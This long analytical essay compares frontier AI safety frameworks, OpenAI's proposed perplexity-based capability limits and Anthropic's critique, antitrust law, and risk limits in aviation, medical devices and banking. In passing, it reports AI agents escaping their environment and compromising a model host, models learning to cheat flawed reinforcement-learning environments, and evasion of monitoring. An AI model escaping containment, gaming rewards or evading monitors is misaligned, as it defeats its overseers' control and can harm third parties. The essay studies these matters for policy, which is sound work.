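Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. In 2025, METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found much the same elements in most of them.

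Suppose a developer is worried that its model could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. It defines that capability as a threshold in its safety framework, then tests the model at set intervals, trying hard to get its best performance so that the tests don't understate what it can do. Below the threshold, ordinary precautions are enough. Once the model gets close, the developer has to block dangerous requests from customers and protect the weights against theft, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. If it can't do these things in time, it holds back deployment, and under some frameworks it also halts further development. The framework also sets out who inside the company makes these decisions and how the company may change the policy.

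Most frameworks cover the use of AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons, and many also cover AI that speeds up AI research. They have little bearing on whether a triage tool gives too low a priority to patients who use interpreters. A model can pass every test in its developer's framework and still be a poor choice for an emergency department, because the developer was testing for catastrophic risks. The hospital therefore still needs to do its own assessment.

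The frameworks also set different risk thresholds, and each company can change its own. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such a clause, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

### A shared limit on capability

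By autumn 2026, people at the companies were saying publicly that separate policies were not enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

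On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, describing the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

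On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for a measure called perplexity and made a more concrete suggestion, that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

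#### What perplexity measures

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts after this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards good results.

The tester takes text that the model has not seen and divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the calculation is:

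loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 1. Researchers often report the loss, or log-perplexity, which ranks models in the same order.

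Pachocki defends this measure of intelligence by arguing that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Predicting the next word of a nursery rhyme takes only memory, but when predicting the next line of an unfamiliar computer program, it helps to work out what the program is for.

Perplexity also has practical advantages. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have become obsolete. A benchmark stops being informative when every new model scores close to full marks. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is another candidate for a limit. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so capability would keep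 rising under a cap.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. With natural logarithms, that would mean the annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. This acceleration is a reason to settle the limits soon for anyone who wants time to build safeguards.

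#### What a limit would require

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. This would depart from the Seoul commitments, in which each company picks its own thresholds, and bring AI a little closer to aviation.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is sensible, but it requires two difficult measurements, one of the model and one of the people monitoring it, and perplexity helps only with the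 first.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

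Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's combined score for general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

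Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Most safety measurements are harder to game. If an aircraft maker understated an engine's thrust, for example, the aircraft's climb performance would reveal it.

The remaining objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that can earn its reward by cheating in a badly designed environment may learn to cheat. Lorica points out that developers held at a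 limit could also spend the time finding better ways to train models, and might then progress very quickly once the limit rose.

Other critics pointed out that companies' scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on how text is divided into tokens and on which text is used for the test. If one company's tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and its model can look worse than an equally good rival. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of that distortion. The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI used its own private code, which Anthropic presumably can't have, and if OpenAI published the code, other developers' models might be trained on it. An outside body could test everyone's models on a secret text, though the companies would have to let that body measure unreleased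 models.

The test set is also small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible.

Pachocki can answer some of these criticisms because the proposed limits combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a much weaker one to a limit that also counts what the finished model can do. A second measure would also make the limit harder to game, because a developer that reported a high loss for a model with outstanding capability scores would have to explain the mismatch.

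Kaplan suggests continuing to track loss and adding three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. Loss comes from a short calculation on a fixed text, while a measure of evasion depends on how skilfully testers try to elicit it and whether the model detects the test.

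Both companies accept the idea of shared measures for pacing development and would use loss as one of them, but they disagree about how far to rely on it. On the evidence Kaplan published, loss can't be relied on very much by itself. Mowshowitz, who favours publishing the figures, reads OpenAI's data as similarly showing that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved greatly. A perplexity limit would have registered hardly any change during that time.

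### Competition and antitrust law

According to Constantin, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and the world may be no safer if the less careful company takes the lead.

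The standard argument for shared limits is that if every developer stops at the same point, none gains by stopping later. This works only among developers who join and can tell whether the others are complying, and it fails if a well-funded company stays out. Even so, some caution has proved possible without any agreement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Pachocki's decision to publish prompted a similar disclosure from Anthropic within two weeks, so one company's openness can at least sometimes encourage another's.

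A pact among the leading developers not to build models above a certain ability could also raise antitrust problems, because it could look like an agreement to withhold a better product. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. If the largest companies wrote the limits, those limits might also favor their own models and hinder newcomers.

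Good intentions are not a complete defence against antitrust claims. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition. In 1988 the court considered a case against makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. They had packed a meeting of a fire protection association with new members to vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical safety code. The court held that antitrust law could apply to them, even though many local governments routinely adopted the code.

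Developers can reduce the legal risk in several ways. US courts generally weigh the benefits of a genuine safety standard against its harm to competition, and they are more likely to accept a standard that outsiders help to write and any company can meet. Publishing measurements, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, is safer than exchanging them privately. Developers can also act separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories would individually adopt the common limits. That sounds less like a pact, but a court could still infer an agreement if the laboratories had coordinated privately. A group that wants more certainty can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

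A legislature could settle the antitrust question by creating an exemption or by writing the limits into law, so that companies would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing on one. The White House Accord does neither. Altman has said that discussing perplexity would further the promise developers made in the accord to establish standards and best practices. The accord gives developers political encouragement to talk, but a president's signature on a voluntary agreement does not exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.

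## Estimating risk and deciding how much is acceptable

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a limit on AI, and neither has said where the limit should be. Setting one requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which regulators, manufacturers and banks do routinely. They start by sorting failures or products by the harm they could do, but they differ in who sets the limit and whether it is a number.

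### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft engineers start with a function, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, and work out what would happen if it failed. They call each possible outcome a failure condition. A blank airspeed display is one, and a display that shows the wrong speed is another. Showing the wrong speed is usually more dangerous, because pilots can see at once that a blank display has failed.

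The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five categories and sets a lower permitted probability for those with worse effects. The table's last column gives the matching level of software rigour in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | E |
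| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

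The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one in every million flight hours. (Someone who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness points out.) They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and reasoned that a new design should do no worse:

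1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour, for all system failures together

A manufacturer could not check a design against this total until it had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

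An older European version of the guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The other two inputs were also rough estimates, so the derivation is a weak argument for one in a billion over, say, one in 300 million. The safety record since then is a better argument. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

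The limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each failure condition separately. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, and a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening. With 100 such conditions, there would be about nine catastrophes on average. The method therefore relies on most failure conditions being well below the limit.

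Engineers rarely need any single part to be this reliable. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the main pump fails when the backup pump has already failed unnoticed. If the chance that the backup has failed is 1 in 1,000, and the main pump fails once in a million flight hours, multiplying the two gives a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire could destroy both pumps at once, so the FAA also expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure.

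One rule does not depend on probability: engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and no such failure may be catastrophic, however reliable the part. A low calculated probability is also not enough by itself if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics.

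### Software gets a level instead of a probability

A pump's maker can measure how often pumps of that type wear out. Software does not wear out, but a program that contains a mistake will fail whenever circumstances trigger the mistake. Nobody can say how often that will happen without knowing what the mistake is, and a complex system has too many possible states to test them all.

The industry therefore controls how carefully manufacturers develop the software. The software's level normally depends on the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to, and the level determines how much work the manufacturer has to do. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E.

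A warning might be designed to sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests must run every instruction in the program at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the warning has to sound in one test and stay silent in another. If the programmer wrote "or" where the design said "and", a test with the aircraft low and the gear up and another with the aircraft high and the gear down would satisfy level B but miss the mistake. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. This requires a test with the aircraft low and the gear down, in which the faulty program would sound the warning when it should be silent.

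RTCA and EUROCAE, which publish the standard, caution that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so an engineer cannot enter "level A" into the calculation as one in a billion. Although aviation is the sector best known for numerical targets, it grades software by the effort that went into it. An AI developer who is asked for a failure probability is therefore being asked for a figure that aircraft software makers do not supply.

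### Medicine weighs the risk against the benefit

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, which determine the controls that apply to them. An elastic bandage is in Class I and needs only the general controls that apply to almost all devices, such as accurate labelling. An infusion pump is in Class II, which adds special controls for that type of product, such as particular tests or warnings. A pacemaker is in Class III and needs premarket approval. The FDA sets no maximum probability of harm for any class. When deciding whether to approve a device, it weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness.

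Software inside a device has its own safety classes under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. Class A is the least severe, the reverse of aviation's lettering. Under the 2015 version, software is in class C if its failure could create an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, and in class B if the worst likely result is a less serious injury. Other software is in class A. The manufacturer must document the software's architecture for classes B and C, and must also document a detailed design for class C.

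The assessor must assume that the software will fail, then consider what else would protect the patient. If a programming error could make the infusion pump deliver ten times the prescribed dose, its software belongs in class C. Adding a mechanical valve that cannot pass more than a safe amount, whatever the software commands, might move the software to a lower class. Like the aviation levels, these classes can be assigned without guessing how often the software will fail.

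Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer's senior managers set a policy for acceptable risk, and the plan for each device contains specific criteria based on that policy. The manufacturer then estimates the severity and probability of each harm. It can split the probability into how often a dangerous situation arises and how often that situation leads to harm. If air gets into a pump's line once in 10,000 uses, and injures the patient in one of every 100 such cases, the probability of injury is one in a million uses.

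If the result does not meet the criteria, the manufacturer first tries to make the design itself safer, then adds protective measures such as an alarm, and then provides warnings and training. If the risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk. If it does not, the device fails the assessment. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all of the device's remaining risks together against its benefits.

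ISO doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two makers of similar pumps can adopt different criteria. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Medical devices are a partial exception because the manufacturer writes the criteria, although a regulator can reject the result for many products.

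Aviation has no equivalent to the last step of the medical method, which weighs benefits against risks. An airliner that carries more people or burns less fuel is not allowed a higher crash rate. In medicine, a heart pump for patients who would otherwise die within weeks can carry risks that would be unacceptable in a thermometer. AI developers often cite the benefits of their models in a similar way. The comparison is fair for a triage tool, since the patients exposed to its errors might also be seen sooner. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose model that helps criminals attack a water company, because the people who lose their water supply may never have used the model, and nobody asked them to accept the risk.

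### Finance measures what a model could cost the bank

SR 26-2, the US guidance for banks issued in April 2026, defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is the model's influence on business decisions, and the Federal Reserve suggests that a bank could measure it by the size of the portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank above other models.

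Suppose a bank uses one model to predict defaults on $20 billion of mortgages and another to predict daily visitor numbers at its branches. The mortgage model is material because of the size of the exposure. The branch model is probably immaterial, and the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes in how staff use it. A third model that covers a small portfolio could still be material because of its purpose, for example if it helps calculate the capital that regulators require.

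The bank also considers inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions it makes and the weaknesses in its data. A complicated model with little influence can therefore need less attention than a simple one that much of the business depends on. Banks should also assess the risk of all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If ten models use the same forecast of house prices, they may all fail at the same time. Aircraft engineers look for common causes of failure for the same reason.

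The bank itself sets the limit on how often a model may be wrong, since materiality doesn't determine it. For instance, the bank might decide to rebuild the mortgage model if actual defaults exceed the prediction by 25%.

Banks use numerical limits for losses, which are easier to count than injuries or violations of rights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure called value at risk. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $1 million at 95% confidence, there is a 95% chance that it will lose no more than $1 million in a day. The measure doesn't show how large the losses could be on the other 5% of days. A second measure, conditional value at risk, averages the losses on those days.

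### Why AI developers set limits on capability

AI developers could in principle adopt a limit like aviation's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. One of its examples is a rule that a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Most frontier developers instead use capability thresholds, which concern only what the model can do.

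The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that its members' frameworks concentrate on harms that are severe and large in scale, have a credible path from the model, might happen too fast to stop or reverse, and would be more likely with the model than with existing tools. There is no agreed figure for "severe", though the Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The frameworks in effect cover only the bottom row of aviation's table, so a model that often causes minor harm would not cross any of their thresholds.

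Members then apply two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. If a model crosses it, the developer applies a second threshold, which is whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release or further training. Developers can test for the first with some precision, but the second is a matter of judgement, and the companies describe it in general terms. OpenAI considers whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

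A formula that Touzet and colleagues take from earlier research helps to explain why developers prefer to work with capability:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose tests show with certainty that a model can break into hospital networks, so the first probability is 1. One analyst puts the chance that somebody will try this within a year at 10%, and the chance that an attempt will disrupt patient care at 20%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 2%. Another analyst, just as well informed, chooses 1% and 5%, and gets 0.05%. The estimates differ by a factor of 40, although both analysts accept the same test result. Rerunning the test would not resolve the difference, because the developer cannot observe the intentions of criminals or the defences of every hospital.

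Other safety-critical industries have methods for estimating such probabilities, but they don't work well for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the classical methods assume engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail. A general-purpose model operates in too many settings for that, and it can make errors that are hard to notice. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers have few past incidents to count, and that much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

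Companies probably also prefer capability thresholds because, unlike risk thresholds, they don't require a company to state publicly what chance of mass casualties it is prepared to accept. Koessler and colleagues observe that any company that releases a frontier model already accepts some risk, for example a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon.

The drawback of capability thresholds is that nobody can tell whether staying within them keeps people safe. A capability score is one input to a risk estimate, and the same ability can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. Ziosi and colleagues add that when a threshold isn't tied to a particular way of causing harm, it is hard to judge which safeguards are strong enough. They also consider capability a poor guide to risks such as violations of fundamental rights. Other harms come from too little capability,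 which a threshold for excessive capability won't detect.

Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which testers would mostly use day to day. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits similarly, to decide which safety measures are adequate. A limit can also be a range. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI regulator could likewise leave room for judgement between two figures.

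The plan is sound, but its middle step is still difficult. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that researchers had not agreed on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft's framework at 10% on whether risk modelling supported its thresholds. In it, Microsoft promised to keep risk at "an acceptable level" but did not show that its thresholds would achieve this for any type of risk.

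### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer can avoid estimating total risk by estimating only a new model's marginal risk, which is the amount it adds to existing risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a generally sensible approach, because comparisons can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are unknown.

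Deployers make similar comparisons. The hospital group could compare the triage tool with its nurses because it knew which patients had needed urgent treatment. In many cases the right answers are unavailable, too expensive to collect or known only years later, but an organisation must still judge whether an AI system is riskier than the process it would replace. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses these cases.

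Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only 2023 technology, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they mean. A model that gives step-by-step help with a cyberattack might add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with a rival's model from last month.

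In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's highest threshold applied only if a harmful scenario would not occur without its particular model. Anthropic measured initial risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI had a similar clause, but it had to confirm that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

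#### How total risk can creep upwards

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and every developer promises that a new model will raise the existing risk by no more than a tenth. The first release takes it to 1.1%, and the second developer starts from there. After ten releases the risk is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%, and after 20 it is about 6.7%, even though every developer has kept its promise. If they had all used the original 1% as the baseline, the second release could not have added any risk.

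The Frontier Model Forum itself calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially, as in the example.

Developers reasonably reply that a fixed baseline penalises a careful company if its competitors ignore it, and that without industry-wide standards the company may be unable to keep to it. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually becomes less relevant. Above all, safeguards on one model may achieve little if an equally capable model without them is free to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly defends open models, arguing that they add minimal risk if they only reproduce abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. However, most evaluations do not systematically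 measure models against such a baseline, so this often remains an assumption.

The reply works best for deliberate misuse of a capability that is already available in an open model. An attacker needs only one model, and the open one will stay available. The reply is weaker when the competitor's model is closed, because the competitor could still withdraw it or repair its safeguards. It hardly works for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm its own users as well. Williams and colleagues add that people can combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than they could with either one alone. They also doubt that a company can reliably judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, since assessing its own model is already hard.

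Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually in a way that maintains or improves safety. Under a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so the minimum rises as trains improve. If an AI developer compares its model with the least protected rival, the minimum falls whenever a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

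Medical devices come closer to the AI problem. A manufacturer can rely on a new device's substantial equivalence to an earlier one, which may itself have reached the market that way. After many small changes, the newest device may have little in common with the first. Critics call this "predicate creep" because the earlier device is known as the predicate. The FDA at least sees each comparison and can reject it.

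The two baselines measure different things, so a developer could report both. The increase in risk over existing models indicates whether withholding the new model would make much difference. The increase since a fixed date shows how much risk has accumulated, and a regulator or a group of developers could set a limit on that increase. The Frontier Model Forum favours more consistent practice across the industry, but its members had not agreed on a baseline when it published its report.

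### Combining fixed requirements with probabilities

In their December 2025 paper, Touzet and colleagues reviewed risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They distinguish two methods. The deterministic method sets a fixed requirement that a product must withstand a stated event, however unlikely, and the product either passes or fails. In a probabilistic assessment, analysts list as many possible accidents as they can and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be.

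Nuclear regulators use both fixed scenarios and probability estimates. A reactor has to survive a major break in its cooling pipes even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Analysts also estimate the frequency of thousands of accident sequences. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island increased the influence of probability estimates because it involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to predict with fixed scenarios. Similarly, an airliner must meet probability targets and also be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off.

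The other industries rely on probabilities to different degrees. Banks rely mainly on them, and their regulators add stress tests, in which a bank must show that it could survive a specified recession or market crash. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies on them least. It does not accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them, and requires evidence from observation, measurement or tests. Engineers still use probabilities for hazards with no track record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

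Touzet and colleagues conclude that every industry they examined combines the two methods. The evidence is weakest for cybersecurity, where their main example of a fixed method is a system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The scores help an organisation decide what to repair first, but they do not require a system to withstand anything. The finding is convincing for the other industries. Combining the methods makes sense because a fixed requirement still protects people if the probability estimate is wrong, and a broad search for possible accidents can reveal combinations of events that no one thought to include in the requirements.

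Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that these harms cannot happen. This is stricter than aviation rules, which permit catastrophic failures at a very low rate. Nobody can currently provide such proof, because developers cannot list all the credible accidents for a general-purpose model, models sometimes find ways around the rules they are given, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

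Deployers can place fixed requirements on what surrounds the model without waiting for that research. The hospital group could require a nurse to check every waiting patient again within 30 minutes, regardless of the tool's ranking. The rule would limit the damage from a bad ranking even if nobody knew how often bad rankings occurred, much as the mechanical valve protects a patient from errors in the pump's software. It would take nursing time, and the group would have to make sure the checks still happened on busy nights.

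The table sets out how the limits themselves differ among the four fields.

| Field | Unit of risk | Who sets the limit | Is the limit a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Probability of each failure condition per flight hour, according to its severity | The regulator | Yes for equipment failures, but software has a level of rigour instead |
| Medical devices | Probability and severity of harm, weighed against medical benefit | The manufacturer, though a regulator can reject many products | Only if the manufacturer chooses one |
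| Bank models | Financial consequences for the bank | The bank | Often for a model's performance, but the US guidance contains none |
| Frontier AI models | Dangerous capability, or risk added to a chosen baseline | The developer | Rarely; tests produce scores, but companies usually describe acceptable risk in words |

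## What counts as evidence that a system is safe enough

A limit on risk has little effect unless someone can show that a product stays within it. An aviation reviewer mainly reads records that connect each requirement to a passed test. A medical device reviewer looks for results in patients or a close resemblance to an older device. A bank compares its models' predictions with what later happened. AI developers mostly offer tests of what a model can do, sometimes with a written argument about what the results mean.

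### Tracing aircraft software from requirement to test

Evidence under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, begins with requirements. For a landing gear warning, one requirement might be that the crew hears an alarm whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with the gear up. Engineers split this into detailed requirements, such as how often the software reads the altitude and what it does when two altimeters disagree. Programmers write code to meet them. Testers base their tests on the requirements, not the code, because a test copied from the code would repeat the programmer's mistakes.

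The manufacturer records the links between all of these in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and test results, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Tracing back from the code also reveals any line that does something no requirement calls for.

Structural coverage checks the tests themselves. As they run, a tool records which parts of the program they exercise, in as much detail as the software's level requires. Code that never runs suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct.

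This does not work for a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Suppose a network has to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of such a network. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a network puts every picture through much the same multiplications and additions, so a picture without a runway would exercise the code as thoroughly as a picture with one.

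The network's behavior depends on its weights, and there may be millions of them. No engineer wrote them, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The requirement itself is also hard to write, since no one can define a runway in terms of pixels. The training pictures in effect replace the detailed requirements, so a reviewer has to examine the pictures.

### EASA's learning assurance

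In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA proposed a process called learning assurance to fill this gap. It is meant to give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network will perform well enough on inputs it has never seen. It is part of the normal aviation process, which still covers the rest of the system.

For the runway camera, engineers would first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. These conditions include distance from the runway, time of day, weather and camera properties such as blur from vibration. The engineers also set requirements for where the data comes from, how accurate it is and how people label it. Experts then check that the list of conditions is complete and correct.

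Engineers then collect data. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. Five bands of distance, four times of day and five kinds of weather make 100 cells. If only three pictures show a runway in snow at dusk, the engineers can gather more, create artificial ones, or declare that the system does not work in those conditions. EASA concedes that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work, because nobody has reliable information on how often every condition occurs. The cells also leave out anything the engineers didn't think of, such as a road beside the airport that looks like a runway.

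The engineers divide the pictures into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and adjust the settings, and keep the test set for the final evaluation. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no pictures with the other two. A careful reviewer would also check that all frames from one landing are in the same set, since two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture.

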